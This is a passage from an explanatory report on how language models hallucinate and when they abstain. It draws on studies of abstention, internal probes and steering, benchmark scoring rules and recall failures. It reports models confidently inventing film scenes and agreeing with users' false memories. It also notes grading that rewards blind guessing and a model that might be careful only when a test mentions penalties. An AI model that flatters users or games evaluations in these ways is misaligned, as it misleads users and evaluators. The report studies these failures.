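The three tests gave conflicting results on whether reasoning makes a model more likely to abstain. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. The figures from Yu and colleagues are for 64 frames, and those from Pramono and colleagues are for the standard prompt.

| Test by | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B: 66% | DeepSeek R1 Distill: 46% |
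| Kirichenko and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B: 71% | s1.1: 43% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B: 36% | Thinking version: 43% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B: 60% | Thinking version: 43% |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-5-chat: 20% | GPT-5: 34% |
| Pramono and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off: 34% | Thinking on: 49% |
| Pramono and colleagues | Qwen3-VL Instruct: 38% | Qwen3-VL Think: 29% |
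| Pramono and colleagues | GPT-5, reasoning off: 12% | High reasoning: 10% |

The comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for GPT-5 in the last row best isolate the effect of reasoning, because they change a setting on what is nominally the same model. Reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and made little difference for GPT-5. Most of the other rows compare models that also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

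Pramono and colleagues also looked for doubt in the reasoning that preceded wrong answers to questions whose evidence had been removed. Qwen3-VL Think's reasoning contained doubt most often, in 24% of the cases they classified, but the model still answered. Longer reasoning can reveal a problem without changing the answer. The evidence no longer supports a general claim that reasoning makes models guess more, although the 2025 results seemed to support one.

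### What the model's internal state contains

If a model's intermediate steps can include doubts that its answer leaves out, its internal numbers might also show signs of doubt. Pramono and colleagues recorded those numbers while Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, processed the videos and questions. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers from one layer of the model to predict whether the question is answerable.

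The researchers measured the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks an unanswerable example as more likely to be unanswerable than an answerable one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the probe scored between 0.57 and 0.91. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of 37 layers for each combination after seeing the results.

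The probe's 0.91 came from training on the videos with walls and testing on faulty questions about dice, falling balls and seesaws. The two halves of each test pair use the same video, so detecting walls would not have helped the probe. The probe also did nearly as well when the researchers kept only the voids that the model had wrongly answered. For those examples, the model gave an answer even though its internal numbers reflected that the evidence was insufficient.

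The researchers then tested whether this internal signal affects what the model writes. They used a technique called steering, in which they took the average difference between the model's internal numbers on voids and on controls, and added it while the model was answering controls. With a prompt that allowed "I don't know", abstention on the controls rose from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the same difference on voids lowered abstention from 67% to 32%. So the signal can influence abstention, but the abstentions on controls are false ones, and increasing them would not help a user.

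Under the standard prompt, adding the difference raised abstention on controls only from 0% to 1%. The researchers suggest that the prompt keeps the model from expressing the signal. This effect seems to vary between models. It was partial in Google's Gemma 4 E4B, and in LLaVA-Video-7B adding the difference worked about equally well with either prompt.

They conclude that the models' main problem is expression, not perception. That claim is too strong for their evidence. Several of the probes were weak, and Qwen3-VL-8B got only 54% of the answerable questions right, so it must often misread what is in plain view. Only three small open models could be examined this way, because the companies behind Gemini and GPT-5 don't give outsiders access to their models' internal numbers. This report later discusses why a signal inside a model might fail to reach its answer.

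### Scenes that no film contains

A user's description of something that never happened can also take the place of the missing evidence. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) began with *Good Will Hunting*. After some conversation with ChatGPT about the film, they asked about its scene with a Hitler reference. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a page from RIT, the lead researchers' university, adds that models often included accurate historical details about Hitler in these invented scenes, which made them more believable.

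The researchers asked 12 models the same question about 1,000 highly rated films. GPT-5 confirmed a Hitler reference in 46% of the films, and in 68% after the user insisted. Claude Opus 4 did so in 8% and 9%. The researchers estimate that about 12% of the films actually contain one, so the correct answer is sometimes yes, and Claude must have missed or denied a few real references. These percentages measure how readily a model agrees, so they can't be read directly as error rates.

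The main experiment tests each model on its own falsehoods. First, the model writes two true and two false statements about each film. Then, in a separate conversation, it marks each statement as true or false, or says that it doesn't know. Finally, a user presents the two false statements as favourite scenes. This is a kind of matched pair, with the same scene but a different attitude from the user.

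In the last stage, DeepSeek's model accepted 64.6% of the false scenes and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 58.7%. GPT-5 accepted 13.3% and Grok 4 accepted 11.2%, while Claude Opus 4 accepted very few. DeepSeek's model praised a nonexistent scene in *The Shawshank Redemption* in which Red tries to escape in a laundry truck. GPT-5 corrected a user who claimed that Andy Dufresne was recaptured, and explained how the story ends.

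Lack of knowledge explains little of this. When Gemini gave a definite verdict on its own statements in the second stage, the verdict matched its earlier label 94% of the time. For DeepSeek, the figure was 92%. Most of the false scenes that a model accepted were ones it had already marked as false. Grok was about as accurate as Gemini and DeepSeek in the second stage, so a test that stopped there would have missed the large difference between them.

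The ranking is not a general guide to the companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small, fast model, Claude Opus 4 was the largest in its range, and all of these companies have since released newer models. The researchers also relied on the models to label their own statements, so a few of the "false" scenes may be real. In an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff, one of the researchers writes that it isn't clear why some systems resist falsehoods better than others.

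This weakness matters for people looking for a half-remembered film, because they often misremember it. Someone might say "I love the part of film A where he burns the letter" when the character only reads it. A model that agrees has confirmed a false memory and probably the wrong film. Giving the model an image may not prevent this. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that a question with a false assumption can lead a model to accept the assumption even when the image contradicts it.

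Web searches can add misleading evidence. A search for the beach scene might return three confidently written articles about the wrong films. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,775 examples that combine images with retrieved material, some of it conflicting or insufficient. The benchmark excludes questions that models could answer without the retrieved material. When that material was noisy or misleading, the models usually failed to abstain. Models with search tools therefore still need to be tested on whether they can abstain.

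### How far to trust the scores

All of these tests use language models to classify replies as abstentions or acceptances, and these judges make mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues used the small Llama 3.1 8B as a judge and found that it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. They also showed the judge whether abstention was the desired response, which could have biased its verdicts towards that response and raised the models' scores. With errors of this size, the differences of a few points between the three sizes of Llama are too small to interpret. A fall from 71% to 43% is harder to attribute to judging errors, unless the judge was especially inaccurate on the replies of reasoning models.

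Pramono and colleagues used a panel of three larger models as judges, and all three agreed in 88% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the task. The panel is probably more reliable, though the judges can make the same mistake.

The tests also define abstention differently. "It might be A" is a reasonable reply to the beach request with one clue. Kirichenko and colleagues told their judge to count a sufficiently clear expression of uncertainty as abstention, so this reply would probably pass their test. It would fail the test by Pramono and colleagues, where a hedged reply that still commits to an answer counts as an answer. Comparing 71% in one test with 49% in the other therefore makes little sense.

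Many of the questions, such as "How many boxes are left?" with no earlier mention of boxes, are also unlike anything a person would send to a chatbot. A model that has seen thousands of exam questions may answer with a number because the question looks like part of an exam, but still ask for details in an ordinary conversation. The standard prompt in the physics test told the model that it was part of a robot and that accuracy and efficiency were both critical, which may have discouraged it from abstaining.

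Real film requests also rarely divide so neatly into answerable and unanswerable. In the beach request, film A is at 36% after one clue and film B is at 72% after two. A test with only two labels would have to label each of these cases answerable or unanswerable. Whether 72% is enough to justify an answer depends on how much worse a wrong title is than no title, and none of these tests specifies that.

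### When the prompt allows "I don't know"

In the physics test, Pramono and colleagues also tried a guided prompt, which added one sentence telling the model not to guess and to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The best PECS rose from 0.292 to 0.568, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached with a low reasoning budget. That model's abstention recall rose from 30% to 86% and its false abstention rate from 1.5% to 4.9%, while its accuracy hardly changed.

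Yu and colleagues instead removed the instruction not to guess. They report that refusals on unanswerable questions fell by nearly half for most of the models that had previously refused, although they plot the results only for the Qwen3-VL family. The shorter prompt still told the models to answer only from the frames, which should have been enough to rule out guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain led models to abstain on more of the questions where they should, without causing many more false abstentions.

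Such an instruction can both reveal an ability the model already had and make it refuse more easily. Suppose a model has some internal measure of doubt and receives 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. With a very high threshold for abstaining, it abstains on 10 of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. With a lower threshold, it abstains on 80 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones. The measure of doubt is the same in both cases, but the lower threshold lets the model use it. If the measure didn't distinguish the two kinds of question, lowering the threshold would raise both numbers equally.

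By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro could already tell most of the voids from the controls. Gemma 4 E4B was worse at this. The guided prompt raised its recall from 43% to 76%, but also raised its false abstention rate from 2.8% to 25.6%.

The instruction's value also depends on how many requests are unanswerable. If 100 out of 1,000 requests can't be answered and the rates from the physics test hold, the instruction would prevent 56 guesses by Gemini 3.1 Pro and cause about 31 extra refusals of answerable requests. With Gemma 4 E4B, it would prevent 33 guesses and cause about 205 extra refusals.

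## Score answers so that a blind guess does not pay

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only help. A chatbot that always answers the one-clue beach request with film A has an accuracy of 36%, compared with zero for one that always replies that the clue fits too many films.

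Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. At least one answer must have some chance of being right, so giving it earns more than zero on average, while abstaining earns zero. The proof assumes that abstentions never earn credit, so it doesn't apply to tests like *AbstentionBench*, which count abstaining as the right response to some questions.

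How much a model gains by guessing depends on how much information it has. A model that picked birthdays at random would get about 10 right in 3,650 attempts, which would barely raise its score. It would gain much more if 36% of its guesses were right, even though each guess would still be more likely to be wrong than right.

Kalai and colleagues also imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that signals uncertainty when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guessing model gets higher accuracy, so a developer who chooses between versions by accuracy will prefer it. The researchers think this helps explain why confident errors survive post-training.

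To find out how common this kind of grading is, they looked at ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include SWE-bench, in which models fix real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't meaningfully help the user. "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer.

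Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the survey dates from mid-2025. It also leaves out some tests that do reward abstention, such as the Bias Benchmark for QA. One question there is which of two people of different religions planted a bomb. The text gives no evidence against either, and the correct choice is "unknown". The survey also can't show how much developers' decisions depend on these scores. But Google and OpenAI both published results on several of the ten benchmarks when they released models, so they at least expect customers to look at those results.

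### Two models with similar accuracy

SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which separates wrong answers from unanswered questions. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues use the test to compare o4-mini, an older reasoning model, with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 family. Their figures come from the GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance report that OpenAI published with that family in August 2025.

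| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than the newer model. For every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more and got two more right and 49 more wrong. If the two models know about the same amount, about 4% of those extra guesses were right.

The newer model is more cautious, but it isn't reliable. It declined about half the questions and was right on only 22 of the 48 it answered, or 46%. A reader who saw only the abstention rate might expect its answers to be more accurate than that.

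### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

The last set of tests left it unclear whether a 72% chance of being right is enough to justify naming a film. A scoring rule can settle this by setting the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer, where t is the answer threshold, the confidence above which answering is better than abstaining.

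To see why the rule works, let p be the probability that the answer is right. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator of the last fraction is positive for any t below 1, so the expression is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. Abstaining earns 0. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t.

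The table applies the rule to the beach request with one clue, when film A has a probability of 36%, and with both clues, when film B has a probability of 72%.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong title | Expected score for A after one clue | Expected score for B after two clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.28 | +0.44 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.56 | −0.12 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.40 | −1.80 |

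With t at 0, the rule is the same as plain accuracy and any guess pays. At 0.5, the chatbot should decline after the first clue and name B after the second. At 0.75 it should decline both times, although B only just misses. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

School examiners have long used the same idea. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a penalty of one third of a point for each wrong answer makes guessing worth nothing on average. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams as tests that have penalised wrong answers.

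The rule greatly changes the SimpleQA comparison. With a threshold of 0.5, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat both models. At any threshold above about 0.04, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher than o4-mini. These scores are recalculated from the published rates, and either model might have behaved differently if the instructions had mentioned a penalty.

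Kalai and colleagues want each test to state its threshold in the instructions so that a model can adjust its answers to it. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines will do well when the penalty for wrong answers is large, but one that usually guesses will do better when it is small, so neither can be best in general. They call adjusting to the stated threshold behavioral calibration, and an evaluator can check for it by asking the same questions with different thresholds. A model calibrated in this way would name film B at a threshold of 0.5 and decline at 0.75, without having to state its confidence as a number.

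They also want developers of the main benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if dozens of better-known tests still reward guessing.

An explicit threshold has a weakness that they don't discuss, which is that a model could learn to be careful when the prompt mentions penalties and go on guessing the rest of the time. Someone looking for a film doesn't tell the chatbot how confident it has to be. The guided prompt in the physics test showed how much one such sentence can change a model's behavior, so a test that always includes one may overstate how careful a model is with ordinary users.

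### AA-Omniscience and its two scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a test called *AA-Omniscience* that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, but doesn't penalise refusals. The original test had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The main score, once called the index and now the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero, so the score amounts to the rule above with t at 0.5.

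The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). The invented counts below show how differently three models can score on the three measures when given the same 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
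| X | 60 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 90% | 24 |
| Y | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| Z | 5 | 1 | 94 | 5% | 1% | 4 |

X is the most accurate and has by far the worst hallucination rate, at 90%. It got 40 questions wrong or left them unanswered, and on 36 of those it gave a wrong answer. The share of all its answers that were wrong is lower, at about 38% (36 of 96).

This has happened with real models. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis page listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57% in its highest setting. A news summary, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, gives its hallucination rate as about 86% with high reasoning, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

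The hallucination rate is also flawed, because a model can lower it by refusing questions it could have answered. Suppose Y refuses ten questions that it used to get right, leaving it with 40 right, 10 wrong and 50 refused. Its hallucination rate falls from 20% to 17%, although it makes as many mistakes as before and answers fewer questions correctly. Its net score reflects the loss, falling from 40 to 30.

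Model Z is an extreme case, but Artificial Analysis once listed a model that resembles it. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate at the time, 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, and a model that small can't store many facts, so it probably refused most of the questions. That may have been the right thing to do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. But the hallucination rate alone doesn't distinguish a model that refuses only the questions it would get wrong from one that refuses nearly everything.

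Even the net score can favor refusal when models perform poorly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch article, reports that all but three of the models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. Those models therefore scored below zero, so a program that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

### Where current models stand

The leading models now score well above zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, a different model leads on each measure.

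| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon: 54 | Claude Opus 5.5: 48 | Claude Fable 5.1: 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max): 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh): 67% | Claude Opus 5.5: 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Argon: 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% | Command A+: 14% |

The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the old one. Comparing old scores with new ones therefore somewhat understates progress since 2025.

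We can roughly estimate the top models' error rates from the published figures. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right and has a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Of every 32 questions it didn't get right, it answered about 22 wrongly, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy x satisfies x − 0.11 × (100 − x) = 54, which gives about 59% right and 4.6% wrong. It answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 and made about a fifth as many errors.

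Which model is better depends on the threshold. Fable 5.1 leads when wrong answers carry no penalty, and Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it at a threshold of about 0.35. At 0.75, where each error loses three points, Fable 5.1 scores about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. Someone trying to remember a film from childhood is barely harmed by a wrong title and might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, while a lawyer who has to look up every citation might not. Again, these scores assume that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty.

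Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but is not among the top three for net score. With so few errors, it could miss the top three only if it got fewer than about half the questions right, so it must leave a large share of them unanswered or only partly answered.

A developer could also raise these scores by training a model on the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private and has compared 86 models' scores on the public and private sets. The public scores were on average 0.2 points lower, and the correlation was 0.991. Widespread memorisation of the public questions would have raised the public scores, so it doesn't seem to have happened. But the comparison can't detect a model that has learned to refuse this style of question in particular, since both sets are written in the same style.

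### Longer answers with citations

Most chatbot replies contain many claims, and a single mark for the whole reply doesn't show how many of them are sound. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) test longer answers over three turns. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. After the model's first reply, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question tells the model to cite sources for its factual claims.

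The researchers used 100 opening questions for each of the first three subjects and took up to five claims from every reply. A program then searched for each cited source, read the full text if it could, and checked whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In programming, the judge assessed each reply as a whole and marked it as a hallucination if it used a package or function that doesn't exist.

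| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search still left almost a third or more of the claims without support, though these models are from late 2025 and both companies have released several since. Search mostly fixed invented sources. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims still attributed something to a real paper that the paper didn't contain, down from 73.8%. In one of the researchers' examples, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when, according to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

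Search didn't help everywhere. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it in programming (29.0% with search, 25.7% without), and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions.

Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply also reappeared later in the conversation, and the hallucination rate tended to rise with each turn in the three subjects with citations. A wrong film title could likewise affect the answers to a user's follow-up questions.

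The percentages need careful reading because an unsupported claim may still be true, and asking a model to cite exact sources from memory is a hard test. The judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, but that check covered only ten replies, all about research. Because the rate counts only the claims a model makes, a short, cautious reply could also score well while telling the user very little. Taking the same number of claims from each reply reduces this problem but does not remove it.

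Developers' own figures can be much lower. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card reports a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, a test of long factual answers, even without browsing. On *HalluHard* without search, the models in that family ranged from 65% to 85%. LongFact covers well-documented topics, while half of the research questions in *HalluHard* started from papers with 5 to 30 citations. A low rate in a system card may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates about an obscure film. SimpleQA has also become less informative, because GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% of it right and about 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong.

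In a smaller experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and papers with real but little-known ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the obscure ones. *PhantomBench* found much less difference between invented and rare concepts, so the gap may depend on the kind of question. Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn to guess about obscure items because the few traces these items leave in the training data give a guess some chance of being right. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the argument about accuracy. If it is right, a model is more likely to give a false answer about a little-known film than about one that doesn't exist.

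### What these tests leave out

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience mostly measure what a model does when it lacks knowledge. Each question has one right answer, and Artificial Analysis says it designed its question-writing process to avoid ambiguity. Someone who knew enough could answer every question correctly.

The beach request is different because one clue isn't enough to identify the film, however much the model has learned. A model might do very well on AA-Omniscience by recognising which facts it never learned, and still confidently answer "film A". That skill doesn't help here, because the model has learned plenty about film A and the scene really is in it. To avoid the mistake, the model has to consider how many other films fit. A low hallucination rate on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle vague requests well.

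Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves such cases out. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. A grader who sees only the question and answer can't tell that the reply is wrong. The grader would also need to know which phones the user meant, just as a grader of the beach request would need to know which film the person was looking for.

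The penalty rule still works for these requests because it needs only the probability that an answer is right, whether the doubt comes from the model's ignorance or the user's vagueness. But it allows only three outcomes, so a chatbot that asks whether the film was in black and white earns 0, the same as if it had refused to answer. Yet if the user says yes, naming film B has an expected score of +0.44 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with −0.28 for naming film A straight away.

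## Find out why a model guessed

Suppose somebody is looking for film B, gives a chatbot only the first clue, and gets the answer "film A". The model may have given A the right probability, 36%, but not mentioned the 64% chance that it was another film. It may also have learned nothing about film B, or have learned about B but failed to retrieve the title. The reply is the same in all three cases, but asking the user a question would be the right remedy only in the first.

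The possible causes act at different times, from pretraining to the moment of answering.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Pretraining teaches a model to produce text like its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this alone leads to errors, even if every statement in that text is true. They start from an easier task, labeling statements as valid or false. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. A tester can use any language model for this task by labeling a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements.

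The proof gives a minimum for how often the model will write something false:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of wrong labels. The symbol δ (delta) stands for a kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and how often those statements appear in real text.

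Mistakes in labelling lead to mistakes in writing. If the model labels a false statement as true, it gives that statement too much probability and will sometimes write it. If it labels a true statement as false, it gives that statement too little probability, and most of the missing probability goes to false statements because there are far more of them. The 2 is there because each kind of mistake can only happen on half of the test.

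Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of somebody who never appears in its training text, and people in that text always answer such questions with a date. The best the model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and no date reaches it. The model therefore rejects every answer, which is right for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. With two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and a δ of zero, the minimum error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

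A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate this text badly and its δ would be 1. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training optimizes for a better fit.

The training text for a real model includes some people's birthdays and not others. To estimate how often a question will be about somebody new, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the text gives birthdays a million times, and 200,000 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further mentions will be of people who haven't come up yet, and a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors should mostly be about people the text never mentioned. The 200,000 single mentions only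 help to estimate how often such people will come up.

The word "about" is imprecise here, because the theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 8%. With 100 million, the minimum is about 18%.

The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact is written in only one way, and that questions come up in the same proportions as in the text. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, but they expect real error rates to be higher without it. For films, the more doubtful assumption is that the facts are random, so that nothing else the model has learned helps with the answer. This is nearly true of birthdays, but the theorem is a rougher guide to errors about films, because a film's title is somewhat related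 to its genre, period and cast. GPT-4o did better than chance at choosing the titles of films it couldn't have seen.

The published criticism concerns an earlier proof in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which covered neither prompts nor replies of "I don't know". According to *Innovation* (2026), the proof's general bound stops ruling anything out once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. Kalai and Vempala can remove this limit only by adding an assumption about how regular the probabilities are. They also assume that every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true, which is doubtful for films in the same way. The criticism of the bound doesn't automatically apply to the newer theorem, which has a different error term.

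Neither result means that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from stored answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and output "I don't know" for everything else.

Some pretraining errors occur even when the question contains the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as tokens instead of single letters, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D.

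The theorem covers missing knowledge, not vague requests, but imitation could also lead a model to guess when a request is vague. In ordinary text, a description of a half-remembered film is probably followed by a title more often than by a remark that thirty films fit. Suppose a pretrained model knew every film and gave A, B and C their correct probabilities after the first clue. If its answer were sampled from those probabilities, it would name the film the user wants only about 17% of the time (0.36² + 0.18² + 0.11², plus a little for the other films), while always answering A would be right 36% of the time.

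### Subtitles without speakers

A model's sources on a film can also leave out something every viewer knows. Caulfield's *Caption Files and Attribution Reversal in LLMs* examines an error about *Mogambo*. In the film, Clark Gable's character warns that a chimp would "bite your finger off just for fun". Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, attributed the line to Ava Gardner and said the animal was a panther.

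Caulfield then checked what Arc's web searches returned for the next line of dialogue, "We dine at nine." One result was a subtitle file. Most well-known films have these files, which list every line with its exact time but usually don't identify the speaker, setting or action. A model working from one has to infer the speaker from the words.

This would explain how a system can quote a line exactly and get the speaker wrong. It would also explain another of Arc's errors, in which it located a scene to the minute but set it in a military fort instead of a church. A precise time is therefore poor evidence that a system has examined the film. Grok, for example, gave a precise time for a scene that isn't in *Aftersun*.

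The evidence comes from one film, and Caulfield inspected his own tool's search for a neighbouring line, not the search behind Google's summary. He calls the wider explanation a hunch. The model got the faulty file from a web search at the time of the question. The same files may well be in training data, but this case doesn't show that training on them causes errors. The question of who says the line has one answer, so the problem is missing knowledge.

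### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't retrieve

A model that gives a wrong answer about a film in its training data may still have learned about the film. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tried to separate facts that the models never stored from facts that the models stored but couldn't retrieve.

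The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to that fact, then having it continue the text or answer a question about what came next. They tested recall by asking four questions without the text. Two were direct, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They sampled eight answers to each question, and a model passed if it was right more than half the time.

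GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. GPT-5.2 had stored more than 70% of the facts it got wrong.

Recall was worse for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited pages. Reverse questions were also harder, with GPT-5 recalling 82.9% of stored facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the researchers offered four options.

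Asking a model to name a film from a scene is a reverse question, because articles about films give the title first and the plot later. If the film is also obscure, the model has to deal with both the reversal and the obscurity. A model might accurately describe a film's beach scene when given the title, but fail to name the film when given the scene.

Calderon and colleagues may overstate the share of failures that are due to recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of the two storage tests, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The text before a fact, typically about 100 words, could also help a model infer an answer it hadn't stored, although the researchers tried to remove guessable facts. And developers probably favour Wikipedia as a source, so a film known only from a few reviews could be missing altogether.

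Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. Each question needed only one step, so the researchers think reasoning mostly helps models retrieve facts rather than deduce them. Reasoning has a mixed record in tests of abstention, but it can help a model find a film title it has learned, even if it doesn't help the model answer that the clues fit several films.

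### The first token of an answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which recall fails. They tested 16 open models, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, on short factual questions. They recorded each model's normal answers, then asked the questions again, this time supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model write the rest. This method, which they call first-token cueing, resembles helping a person who can't think of a name by giving its first sound.

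When the correct answer was at least two tokens long, the cue corrected 40% to 50% of errors in all but the three weakest models, where it corrected as few as a fifth. In Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers examined in detail, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer cues combined. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

An early wrong token is hard to recover from because each later token has to continue the text already written. Suppose the first token of a film title is "After". The title could still be *Aftersun* or *After Hours*, but it can't be *The Hunger Games* unless the model corrects itself later in the reply. Few film titles start with "After", so the following tokens can have high probabilities even when the first was a poor guess.

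The researchers measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and then fell sharply. Entropy at that token separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as average entropy over the whole answer. Across the 16 models, its AUROC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85, so it is a useful warning in some models and a weak one in others.

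With film titles, the peak might come one token later. So many titles begin with "The" that a model could give that first token a high probability while its probability is still spread across many films.

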